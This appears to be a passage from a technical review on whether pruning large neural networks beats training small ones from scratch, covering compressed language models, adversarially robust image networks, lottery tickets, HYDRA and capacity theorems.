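Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, ran the comparison on a language model with eight billion weights, using the Llama-3.1-8B architecture. They trained it on 200 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word), removed about half of its weights, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained one baseline from scratch on only the 50 billion retraining tokens and another on all 250 billion.

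The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and reading. "2:4" means that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern that some chips can use to save time.

| Method | Removed | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron-width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
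| FLAP | Channels and attention heads | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Channels | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | Weights in a pattern | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Weights in a pattern | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT | Individual weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

Pruning won by 3.7 to 8.8 points when each network had 50 billion tokens for the final stage. But the pruned networks had a head start of 200 billion tokens, which mattered less with further training. Minitron-depth's lead fell from 10.9 points after 10 billion retraining tokens to 0.8 after 500 billion, and FLAP's fell from 16.4 to 3.8.

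With 250 billion tokens, the networks trained from scratch beat both Minitron versions and the 2:4 version of SparseGPT. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps an advantage only when it removes small units such as individual weights. But FLAP, which removes whole channels and attention heads, has the largest lead over the longer scratch run, at 1.4 points. The FLAP architecture seems to train poorly from scratch, reaching 65.1% compared with 67.5% for the Minitron-width architecture with the same number of weights. Someone training a dense network from scratch could choose the Minitron-width architecture, which, when trained from scratch, beat all four pruned dense networks in the table.

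The Minitron-width result is doubtful. In a more detailed table that uses a different score for one of the tests, the pruned network averaged 69.4% after 30 billion retraining tokens but only 65.7% after 50 billion. It also predicted text better after the shorter run. The scratch network averaged 67.4% after 250 billion tokens, which beats the pruned network's 50-billion-token result but not its 30-billion-token one. Something probably went wrong in one of the runs. Minitron-depth improved steadily with more tokens, so the finding that it did worse than the longer scratch run is more trustworthy.

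The pruned networks also used more computation for the same number of tokens, because their first 200 billion tokens went through the full-size model. Based on the paper's figures for computation per token, the four pipelines that produced dense networks used about 1.6 to 1.7 times as much computation as the longer scratch runs. With that much computation, the scratch networks could have trained on roughly 400 to 420 billion tokens. After a somewhat longer run of 500 billion tokens, scratch networks with the FLAP and Sheared LLaMA architectures reached 66.9% and 67.0%, compared with 66.5% and 65.9% for the pruned versions. Equal computation would therefore probably remove most or all of these two pruning methods' advantage.

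For networks with individual weights removed, the computation was already about equal, because zeros save no time on the chips Xu and colleagues used and a sparse network takes as long per token as the full model. Pruning still led by 0.9 points with Wanda and 1.2 with SparseGPT. These leads are small, and the paper's error estimates for the individual tests imply a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for each average. Every figure also comes from one training run. The networks trained from scratch kept their masks fixed. Moving masks might have narrowed the gap, since they sometimes did better than fixed ones in adversarially trained image networks.

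The comparison changes if a good large model is already available. Xu and colleagues also applied Minitron-width to Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B. After 50 billion retraining tokens, the pruned model averaged 70.1%, while the network trained from scratch averaged 68.5% after 500 billion. Someone who could download a large robust network would likewise only need to prune and fine-tune it.

### Does the advantage grow with the pruning ratio?

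HYDRA's lead over sparse networks trained from scratch grew from about 4 points at 90% pruning to 17 at 99%, whereas Xu and colleagues report that pruning's advantage in language models shrinks as the pruning ratio rises. Their trend is clear only for removing layers. The table shows the pruned network's lead when both networks train on the same 50 billion tokens.

| Weights removed | Minitron-depth | Minitron-width |
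|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 75% | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | +5.1 |

At 81.3%, depth pruning leaves two of the original 32 layers, which presumably preserve little of what the full model learned. Width pruning keeps all 32 layers, and its lead stays at five points or more.

Adversarial training is only one of several differences between these experiments and HYDRA's. The language models lost at most 81% of their weights, while HYDRA's tests removed at least 90%. The small language models in this table were dense, whereas HYDRA's scratch networks were sparse. At 99% sparsity, a random mask would have cut off most of the first layer's filters.

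Under ordinary training, a pruned image network's lead over one trained from scratch sometimes also grows as more weights are removed. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the equal-computation baseline of Liu and colleagues matched the pruned network when 80% of the weights were missing but trailed it by 0.75 points at 95%. At 95%, both this pruned DenseNet and HYDRA's pruned network made about 11% fewer errors than their scratch-trained counterparts, counting clean errors for the DenseNet and errors under attack for HYDRA. HYDRA's lead was larger in points, at 6.4, because ordinary training leaves few errors to remove.

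The VGG results suggest the opposite. At 95% sparsity, a VGG-19 trained from scratch under ordinary training beat the pruned one by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, while under adversarial training HYDRA's pruned VGG-16 beat the one trained from scratch by a wide margin. Adversarial training may make a large starting network more useful, but the difference could also come from the baselines. The ordinary baseline used a mask from a pruned network and a budget matched to the large network's training, and HYDRA's baseline may have had neither. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, researchers would need to use the same architecture, masks and budgets under both kinds of training.

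### What a matched budget would look like

HYDRA's schedule of 100 epochs of training, 20 of mask selection and 100 of fine-tuning shows how much training a fair robust baseline would need. Suppose that one epoch in the large network costs 1 unit of computation and one epoch in the small network costs $c$ units. If fine-tuning runs at the small network's cost, the whole pipeline costs $100+20+100c$ units. The number of epochs that a scratch baseline could have for the same computation is

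$$E=\frac{120+100c}{c}=100+\frac{120}{c}$$

The table applies this to VGG-16, using the rule that computation falls with the square of the width.

| Final network | Cost per epoch, $c$ | Scratch epochs at equal computation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, hardware can't skip zeros | 1 | 220 |
| Dense, half the filters | 0.25 | 580 |
| Dense, 32% of the filters | about 0.1 | about 1,300 |
| Dense, 10% of the filters | about 0.01 | about 12,100 |

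A half-width dense network trained for 100 epochs would therefore use only about a sixth of the pipeline's computation. The equal-computation rule from 2018 would give it 400 epochs rather than the 580 needed to match the pipeline, because the rule excludes the mask search and the fine-tuning. Pruning with ADMM requires even more computation. When Sehwag and colleagues ran it for comparison, the pruning stage took 100 epochs instead of 20, which would raise the half-width network's matching budget to 900 epochs.

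HYDRA trained against ten steps of PGD, so each weight update took about 11 passes through the network instead of one. This multiplies the compute for both pruning and training from scratch, and leaves the epoch counts in the table unchanged. But the whole pipeline takes about as much compute as 2,400 epochs of ordinary training, which may be one reason researchers put too little compute into the baseline.

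Training the small network for 1,300 epochs might not be a fair test either. Liu and colleagues found that a reasonable number of extra epochs rarely did harm, but they used ordinary training. Under adversarial training, long runs can cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls while the training loss keeps improving. It might be better to use the budget to train several networks with different initial weights or layer widths, then choose among them on separate validation images. Both methods should also use the same training images.

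Unequal computation budgets cast more doubt on some robust results than on others. In the 2023 comparison by Chen and colleagues, the half-width dense networks slightly outperformed the pruned networks with only about a fifth of the computation, even before counting any training of the large network. A matched budget would probably increase the dense networks' lead, but it could shrink HYDRA's lead at 90% and 95%.

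### Small language models and adversarial inputs

*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence on whether compressed language models resist adversarial inputs better than models that were small from the start. It gives both kinds a robustness score that averages several tests. These include AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks reworded to mislead models, and tests on unfamiliar kinds of text. The paper describes no adversarial training of any of the models.

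| Qwen2.5 model | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, trained small | 62.4 |
| 1.5 billion, trained small | 69.4 |
| 3 billion, trained small | 68.8 |
| 7 billion, uncompressed | 67.1 |
| 7 billion, pruned (six versions) | 53.4–61.0 |
| 1.5 billion, stored in 4 bits per weight | 67.3–68.6 |

All six pruned versions of the 7-billion-weight model scored below even the smallest model. Those with a 2:4 or 4:8 pattern kept half of their weights, so the closest match in size is the 3-billion-weight model, which beat them by 8 to 15 points. However, Lin and colleagues didn't retrain the models after pruning. Xu and colleagues found that retraining raised the average accuracy of Llama pruned with the 2:4 version of Wanda from 56.0% to 66.7%, so retraining might have raised the robustness scores too.

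Storing each weight with fewer bits, known as quantization, worked much better than pruning. At 4 bits per weight, the 1.5-billion-weight model needs roughly 0.75 gigabytes for its weights and scored five to six points higher than the 0.5-billion-weight model, which needs about one gigabyte at the usual 16 bits. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend quantizing a larger model over using a very small one. This supports starting with a large model when memory is the limit, but it provides little evidence about pruning because quantization keeps every weight.

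The uncompressed 7-billion-weight model was also slightly less robust than the 1.5-billion-weight one, so pruning had no extra robustness to preserve in this family. AdvGLUE is also a much weaker test than PGD, because it gives every model the same prepared sentences instead of searching for each model's weaknesses.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared pruning, quantization and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They scored each compressed model relative to its own parent, which shows how much compression costs but not whether a natively small model would do better. They did find that good performance on ordinary tasks is an unreliable guide to whether a compressed model has kept its parent's safety, fairness and privacy. Clean accuracy after pruning would be a similarly poor substitute for measuring robustness directly.

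## Experiments that swap the starting weights or the mask

A pruned network keeps a mask and trained weights from the large network. Some methods instead reset the surviving connections to the random values they had before training. Keeping the mask, the trained weights or the initial values while replacing the others shows which of them matters. With 90% to 95% of the individual weights removed, most of the pruned network's advantage seems to come from the mask, and trained weights add about two points at most. In the smallest MNIST networks, however, the starting weights determine whether the network trains at all.

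### Initial weights from a larger network

Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis for ordinary training. It holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the full network when trained alone from its original random weights. To test this hypothesis, Ye and colleagues adversarially trained small MNIST networks with an initialization inherited from a larger network, without pruning. The table compares their robust accuracy with that of networks of the same size trained from ordinary random weights or pruned with ADMM.

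| Width, large to small | Ordinary random weights | Inherited initialization | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 or 16 to 1 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 87.79–92.16 |
| 4 to 2 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 91.77 |
| 8 to 2 | 11.35 | 90.19 | 93.93 |
| 16 to 2 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 89.95 |
| 8 to 4 | 91.38 | 94.66 | 94.27 |
| 16 to 4 | 91.38 | 91.63 | 94.77 |
| 16 to 8 | 93.51 | 95.49 | 95.44 |

The paper concludes that a small network can't become both robust and accurate even with an inherited initialization, which holds for the networks that collapsed into constant classifiers, all at widths 1 and 2. However, all three networks at widths 4 and 8 trained well, and two of them matched the pruned networks. The network that went from width 8 to width 2 also trained, reaching 97.36% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was almost four points below the pruned network's.

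It's unclear why an inherited initialization would help. Without a mask to pick out the useful part, random values drawn for a large network should be no better than random values drawn for a small one. One possible reason is their scale, since many initialization schemes draw smaller weights for wider layers. The result could also be chance, because each figure comes from one run and the success at 8 to 2 falls between failures at 4 to 2 and 16 to 2. In the same team's trials of seven initialization schemes, tiny networks also trained only occasionally.

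The experiment therefore provides little evidence about winning tickets, which need a mask. But it suggests that good starting weights can add two or three points even in networks large enough to train without them.

### Keeping the mask and resetting the weights

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a test closer to the original hypothesis in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removed the smallest 80% of its weights, and adversarially trained the remaining network for 100 epochs. The surviving weights started from their original random values in one version and from new random values in another. The original values led to faster training and higher clean and robust accuracy, though the paper shows the difference only as curves.

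Another experiment varied how the large network was trained before pruning. One version used ordinary PGD-based adversarial training. The other used a single-step attack, which left the large network with 89% robust accuracy against that attack but only 0.4% against 20 steps of PGD. The masks from the two networks worked almost equally well, so a mask can be useful even if it comes from a network with almost no robustness to PGD. With the mask from the network trained with the single-step attack, the pruned VGG-16 reached 45.7% robust accuracy after 60 epochs, compared with 44.8% for the full network after 100.

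*Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training* (2022) found something similar in networks that start from adversarially pre-trained weights and are then transferred to a new task. Masks found by repeated rounds of pruning and retraining were of similar quality whether the retraining was ordinary or adversarial, and both kinds did better than random masks or masks from a single round of pruning.

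Li and colleagues also repeated the MNIST experiment with a small convolutional network, which collapsed in the same way, whereas a VGG-16 trained successfully on the same digits. They concluded that Ye and colleagues had used networks with too little capacity. However, ADMM pruning produced working networks of the same sizes as those that collapsed. Networks of those sizes can therefore hold a robust solution, but training from random weights usually fails to find it.

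In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang and colleagues attributed the collapse to pruning the same share of every layer, which can turn small layers into bottlenecks. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results for inherited and new random weights, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Network | What they removed (60%) | Inherited trained weights | New random weights |
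|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Weights, same share per layer | 82.21 / 48.44 | 82.58 / 46.40 |
| ResNet-18 | Filters, same share per layer | 82.61 / 48.08 | 80.64 / 46.22 |
| VGG-16 | Weights, ranked within each layer | 78.78 / 43.30 | 78.26 / 43.79 |
| VGG-16 | Weights, ranked across the network | 80.26 / 43.51 | 80.23 / 45.22 |
| VGG-16 | Filters, same share per layer | 77.13 / 44.21 | 78.52 / 44.21 |
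| VGG-16 | Channels, ranked across the network | 79.56 / 44.29 | 78.77 / 43.74 |

These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that trained weights help except in plain filter pruning. Trained weights added about two points of robust accuracy in both ResNet-18 cases, including the filter-pruned one, but helped in only one of the four VGG-16 cases. The average gain over all six cases is 0.4 points, even though the networks that started from trained weights had the large network's training in addition to their own.

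A VGG-16 with 90% of its filters removed reached 74.2% clean and 42.4% robust accuracy when it started from new random weights, higher on both measures than with inherited weights. This is direct evidence that the small dense baseline in Sehwag et al. (2019), which reached 37.8%, could have been stronger.

Wang and colleagues then looked for winning tickets. They trained the large network for one epoch, removed some of the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and repeated this until they reached the target size. Removing 90% of the weights this way took only three epochs of training the large network. The resulting VGG-16 had a robust accuracy of 45.15%, compared with 44.36% for a network that kept its trained weights after one-shot pruning. For ResNet-18 the figures were 47.36% and 47.09%. The masks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect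 of the starting weights, but it suggests that fully trained weights aren't needed at this size. With 95% of the weights removed, the tickets' robust accuracy dropped to about 40%.

### Found masks and random masks

None of these CIFAR-10 experiments included a random mask, so they can't show how much a well-chosen one is worth. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, made that comparison with masks found before any training of the large network. They looked for a sparse network that would respond to adversarial training in the same way as the full one. For a mask $m$ and initial weights $\theta_0$, they minimized

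$$\frac{1}{N}\left\|f_{\theta_0}(\tilde X)-f_{m\odot\theta_0}(\tilde X^s)\right\|^2+\frac{\gamma^2}{N^2}\left\|\Theta-\Theta^s\right\|_F^2$$

Here $f$ is the network's output on $N$ training images, $\tilde X$ and $\tilde X^s$ are those images perturbed to fool the full and the sparse network, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the terms. The matrix

$$\Theta=\nabla_\theta f(X)\,\nabla_\theta f(\tilde X)^{T}$$

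describes how a training step on the perturbed images changes the outputs on the clean images $X$, and $\Theta^s$ is the same matrix for the sparse network. If both terms are small, the two networks start with similar outputs and should change in similar ways.

Shi and colleagues proved a limit on how much the outputs can differ during training. If the minimized quantity equals $\alpha^2$, the average squared difference is at most $4(\alpha+4C\varepsilon)^2$, where $C$ depends on how sharply the outputs change with the input. The proof assumes very wide layers and a small learning rate. Even with a perfect match at the start ($\alpha=0$), the limit is still $64C^2\varepsilon^2$, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that such masks work.

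The sparse networks were trained from their original random values and compared with networks that had random masks of equal density. On MNIST, the found masks did much better when only 1% to 5% of the weights remained. A network with a found mask and 1% of its weights was more robust than one with a random mask and 3%. When more than 20% of the weights remained, the difference was not significant. On CIFAR-100, which is much harder, a small convolutional network did significantly better with found masks at the densities tested, from 10% to 90%. The density at which the choice of mask starts to matter therefore seems to depend on how much capacity the task needs.

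Shi and colleagues also tested a version of the method that needs less computation, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. It reached 46.68% robust accuracy with 90% of the weights removed and 45.87% with 95% removed. Their table compares these results with the winning tickets of Wang and colleagues but swaps the two earlier figures. With the swap corrected, the new masks score 1.5 points higher at 90% and 5.8 points higher at 95%. Part of the difference could come from the training schedule, since the new networks trained for 20 epochs while the older ones trained for 240, which gave the older ones more time for robust overfitting.

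### Robust subnetworks without robust weights

A mask can make a network robust even if its weights were never trained for robustness. Sehwag and colleagues applied HYDRA to a normally trained VGG-16 that had 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They left the weights unchanged and used the adversarial loss to search for the best half of them to keep. Without fine-tuning, the subnetwork had a robust accuracy of 43.5%. The same search in an adversarially trained VGG-16 gave 51.4%, half a point below the full network.

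Robust weights added about eight points in this experiment, and the mask alone produced the other 43.5. But choosing the mask was itself a form of adversarial training, which decided whether to keep each of 15.3 million weights instead of adjusting its value. Keeping half the weights also allows the largest number of possible masks. At a 99% pruning ratio, the choice of mask can hold only about a twelfth as much information, so a mask could probably achieve much less without good weights.

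The robust subnetwork that HYDRA found in the ordinary VGG-16 probably came from the mask search rather than from ordinary training. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran a similar search on networks with ordinary training, adversarial training and no training. The subnetworks from adversarially trained networks were always the most robust, but those from untrained networks came second, ahead of those from networks with ordinary training. Ordinary training may therefore even have made HYDRA's search harder.

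The untrained subnetworks were surprisingly robust. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that kept 5% of its random weights had 45.75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.39% for the full network after adversarial training. The mask search took 160 epochs, so it saved no training time, but it left the weights unchanged.

Larger untrained networks also gave better subnetworks. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, Fu and colleagues kept 10.6 million weights of a ResNet-101 and got 40.65% robust accuracy. A ResNet-50 cut to 9.4 million weights reached 35.24%, and an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 with 11.2 million reached 37.09%. The networks differ in depth as well as in starting size, but having more random weights to choose from presumably makes it easier to find a useful combination. This advantage of extra capacity would not depend on training the weights.

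These masks depend heavily on the weight values they were found with. When Fu and colleagues kept the mask, drew new random weights and trained them adversarially, the networks with 5% to 20% of their weights were no more robust than the untrained networks with the original random values, and sometimes less. Training from the original values usually gave the best result of the three. Li and colleagues also found an advantage for original values, but it is stronger here because the search had fitted the mask to those values.

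Subnetworks from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 were more robust than subnetworks from a random one, even after the latter were adversarially fine-tuned. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial training needs extra capacity. The result supports training the large network first, but they removed the same share of weights from every layer, and uneven layer ratios alone added two points or more in the Flying Bird experiments. Fu and colleagues also found no robust subnetworks when they removed whole channels from untrained networks, so such subnetworks can't explain any gains from filter pruning.

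### How much each part contributes

HYDRA's comparison of ways to initialize its importance scores comes closest to isolating the mask. Sehwag and colleagues set the initial scores either in proportion to the trained weights or at random, using one of four common schemes. Every pruned network in the table takes its weights from the same adversarially trained VGG-16 and is then adversarially fine-tuned, so only the mask differs. The last row is the baseline, a sparse network trained from scratch. All figures are robust accuracy under PGD.

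| Starting weights | Mask | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | HYDRA, scores start from weight size | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| Trained | Largest weights | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Trained | HYDRA, scores start at random | 44.8–45.2 | 42.1–42.5 | 36.4–36.8 |
| Random | Scratch baseline | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |

At 90% and 95% pruning, networks with trained weights and a poor mask were only about as robust as the scratch baseline, so HYDRA's entire lead of 3.9 and 6.4 points depends on the choice of mask. The trained weights may still matter, because a good mask may be one that keeps them working together. Sehwag and colleagues did not test this, which would have required training a network with HYDRA's mask from new random weights. The closest test is by Wang and colleagues, who found that trained weights added at most two points and 0.4 on average.

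At 99% sparsity, trained weights with a poor mask beat the scratch baseline by 12 points, and HYDRA's best mask added another five. The weights should not get credit for all 12 points, because even a poor mask from HYDRA has gone through 20 epochs of selection, which may have kept it from cutting off most of the first layer, as a random mask can. Fine-tuning also matters more at this size. In a separate test, HYDRA's network had a robust accuracy of 35.8% before fine-tuning, about six points below its final result.

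The benefit of an inherited initialization is harder to judge. It clearly helps when the mask was fitted to that initialization, but the only evidence that it helps on its own is a few inconsistent MNIST results from Ye and colleagues.

The mask matters less in filter pruning, because a network trained from scratch can copy the pruned network's layer widths exactly. Wang and colleagues retrained six filter-pruned networks with and without their trained weights, at pruning ratios of 30%, 60% and 90%. Keeping the trained weights changed robust accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.9, with an average gain of 0.2. Trained weights were necessary only where training from scratch tends to fail, as in the smallest MNIST networks and perhaps the spiking networks of Schmolli and colleagues, where inheriting the mask without the weights brought no benefit.

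## Theory and measurements of capacity and optimization

A small network trained from scratch can fail to become robust either because no setting of its weights would make it robust or because training doesn't find the settings that would. Starting from a large network and pruning it can help only in the second case, because the pruned network is still limited to what the small architecture can represent.

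The tiny MNIST networks collapsed into constant classifiers because of a training problem. Theory explains fairly well how adversarial training gets stuck there, and gradually raising the perturbation budget can prevent it. For small networks that train normally, the cause of the remaining gap of a few points is still unclear.

### Small robust networks exist

Filter pruning leaves a small dense network, so its result shows directly what that architecture can represent. The MNIST network that Ye and colleagues pruned from $w=8$ to $w=1$ had a robust accuracy of 92.2%, while the same architecture collapsed when trained from random weights. But anyone could copy the pruned network's weights into the scratch network and get 92.2%. In symbols, if $\Theta$ is the set of all possible weights for the small architecture and $L_\varepsilon$ is the adversarial loss, then

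$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}L_\varepsilon(\theta)\;\le\;L_\varepsilon(\theta_{\text{pruned}})$$

Ye and colleagues nevertheless blamed the collapse at $w=1$ on a lack of capacity. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) drew the better conclusion in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, where they argued that small architectures often have robust solutions that adversarial training with a constant budget fails to find. They cited pruned networks as examples.

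The argument doesn't depend on pruning. Ye and colleagues trained the $w=1$ network from scratch 210 times, and about nine of those runs seem to have avoided the collapse. Plain adversarial training can therefore find a robust solution at this size, but it rarely does.

A robust pruned network proves that a robust solution exists, but failing to find one by pruning doesn't prove that none exists, since pruning may also have missed it. This existence argument is slightly weaker for ResNets, because their shortcut connections add together the outputs of different layers, while ADMM chooses which filters to keep in each layer separately. If two such layers keep different filters, their sum has more active channels than the small dense network would have.

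A robust network produced by unstructured pruning shows only that a robust solution exists for its own mask in the full-width architecture. This helps in judging a network trained from scratch with the same mask, but not a narrow dense network or one with a random mask. Removing 90% of the individual weights from VGG-16, for example, leaves nearly all of its filters in place, each with fewer connections. A dense network with the same number of weights has only about a third as many filters, so it cannot contain a copy of the sparse one.

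### What the capacity theorems imply

Several theorems show that fitting data robustly can take more weights than fitting it at all. The best known is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved for a broad class of networks and data. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. Suppose that a network $f$ with $p$ weights fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$, and that its mean squared error is at most $\sigma^2-\tau$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, the part that no function of the input could predict, and $\tau$ is how far the error falls below it. Then, with high probability,

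$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\widetilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

where $\widetilde{\Omega}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ weights are enough to fit $n$ examples, but with so few weights the Lipschitz constant must grow at least like $\sqrt d$. Keeping it constant as $d$ grows takes about $nd$ weights.

The proof starts with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which such a function gives nearly the same output on almost all inputs. The probability that it fits $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. For $N$ such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most about $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights of limited size behaves like a collection of functions with $\log N$ roughly equal to $p$, so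 $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for the network to fit the labels.

This bound applies to every network of a given size, however it was obtained. Bubeck and Sellke also proved a version for sparse networks. If only $s$ of the $p$ weights are non-zero, $s$ replaces $p$ up to a logarithmic factor, because there are at most $p^s$ ways to choose the positions of the non-zero weights. They concluded that training a small network to imitate a large one can't avoid the bound, and the same reasoning applies to pruning. A pruned network and a scratch baseline with the same number of weights therefore face essentially the same limit. The bound may help explain why both are less robust than a large network, but it can't explain why one is more robust than the other.

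Bubeck and Sellke also suggested that their law helps explain the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, though they called the idea highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% once the network had about 200,000 weights, and it kept rising until the network had about 3 million. If MNIST images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions instead of 784, $nd$ is between one and ten million, which is at least near the observed range.

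The pruned networks cast doubt on this interpretation of the jump. A $w=1$ network has only about 13,000 weights, most of them between the second convolutional layer and the hidden units, yet the one obtained by pruning was slightly more robust than the 200,000-weight network trained from scratch. The jump therefore seems to mark the size at which training starts to work rather than the size at which robust networks start to exist. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, and Ye and colleagues reported neither for their pruned networks.

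*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that an architecture can label in every possible way. If an architecture can fit any labels on any $n$ sufficiently separated points in $d$ dimensions and keep each label constant within a fixed distance of its point, its VC dimension must be at least of order $nd$. Without the robustness requirement, an architecture with a VC dimension of order $n\log n$ is enough.

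This theorem doesn't rule out the small MNIST networks because it is about robustly fitting any labels. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, $nd$ is about 47 million, while the VC dimension of a four-layer network with 13,000 weights is at most about half a million, ignoring constants. Such a network can't robustly fit every possible labelling of the images, but it only needs to fit the real one, in which similar shapes usually have the same label.

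More recent bounds also depend on the size of the perturbation. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied the ratio $\rho$ between the perturbation radius and half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. When $\rho$ is below $1/(5n\sqrt d)$, about $\sqrt n$ weights are enough to fit the points robustly, the same as without robustness. As $\rho$ grows, the worst-case requirement rises, and the first hidden layer must have at least $\rho^2\min(n-1,d)$ units when perturbations are measured by Euclidean distance. When perturbations are limited per pixel, as in most robustness experiments, the layer must have at least $\min(n-1,d)$ units for any $\rho$ above one half.

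Even narrow convolutional networks easily meet this minimum width, so it doesn't favour wide sparse networks over narrow dense ones. Each filter produces one unit for every position in the image, so the two filters of the smallest MNIST network give 1,568 units, twice the 784 that the per-pixel bound requires. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values, three filters are enough. The bound therefore doesn't explain any of the measured gaps between pruned and small dense networks.

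The law of robustness also becomes much weaker for some kinds of data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and finds that, for general distributions, a number of weights proportional to $n$ may be enough. For arbitrary data, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $n^{1/d}$, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, showed that the bound has the same order in their main analysis of robust generalization. Ignoring constants, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.01 for MNIST at its full dimension and 2.1 at an effective dimension of 15, so the bound hardly restricts the network. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the original law from squared error to a wider family of losses. None of these results distinguishes between networks of the same size by how they were trained.

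### Why adversarial training can favour a constant answer

A linear classifier shows how adversarial training can produce a model whose output does not depend on the input. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w^\top x$, with no bias term. Its logistic loss on an unperturbed image is $\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$.

The attack wants to make $y\,w^\top(x+\delta)$ as small as possible. Since it can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, its best choice is to move pixel $j$ by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $y\,w_j$. This lowers $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon|w_j|$ for each pixel, or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in total, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversarial loss is therefore

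$$L_\varepsilon(w)=\mathbb{E}\,\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\right)$$

At $w=0$ the classifier ignores the image, and its loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$ under any attack. To see whether a small step away from zero would help, take a step of length $t$ in the direction $v$:

$$L_\varepsilon(tv)\approx\log 2+\frac t2\left(\varepsilon\|v\|_1-v^\top\mathbb{E}[yx]\right)$$

The term $v^\top\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is at most $\|v\|_1$ times the largest coordinate of $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ in absolute value. If no coordinate is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, the bracket is never negative, so no direction lowers the loss. Because the loss is convex, $w=0$ is then a global minimum. If some coordinate is larger than $\varepsilon$, giving that pixel a small weight with the right sign lowers the loss. The constant classifier is therefore optimal exactly when

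$$\max_j\left|\mathbb{E}[y\,x_j]\right|\le\varepsilon$$

With balanced classes, $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_j]$ is half the difference between the two class averages of pixel $j$. The condition holds when the class averages differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every pixel, which is small enough for the attack to make them equal.

For example, suppose $x$ is a single pixel's value minus its average. If the pixel is 0.2 from its average in the direction of the correct class in 70% of images, and 0.2 in the wrong direction in the other 30%, then $\mathbb{E}[yx]=0.7\times0.2-0.3\times0.2=0.08$.

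| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Weight that minimizes the loss | Loss at that weight | Robust accuracy of any positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 1.76 | 0.680 | 70% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.693 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.693 | 70% |

Any positive weight gives a robust accuracy of 70% for budgets below 0.2, because the attack can't push the pixel across its average. But at budgets of 0.08 or more, training sets the weight to zero, because a positive weight would add more loss on the 30% of images it misclassifies than it would remove on the rest. Training can therefore produce a classifier that gives a constant answer even when a considerably more robust one exists.

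Adding more pixels helps a nonlinear classifier but not a linear one. Suppose there are 100 independent pixels like this one and a budget of 0.1. The condition holds for every pixel, so $w=0$ is still optimal. A linear classifier with equal positive weights would be robust on only about 11% of images, while a network that thresholds each pixel at the average and then takes a majority vote would be robust on more than 99.9%. Robust solutions can thus depend on nonlinear steps whose benefit doesn't show while the network still responds to its input almost linearly.

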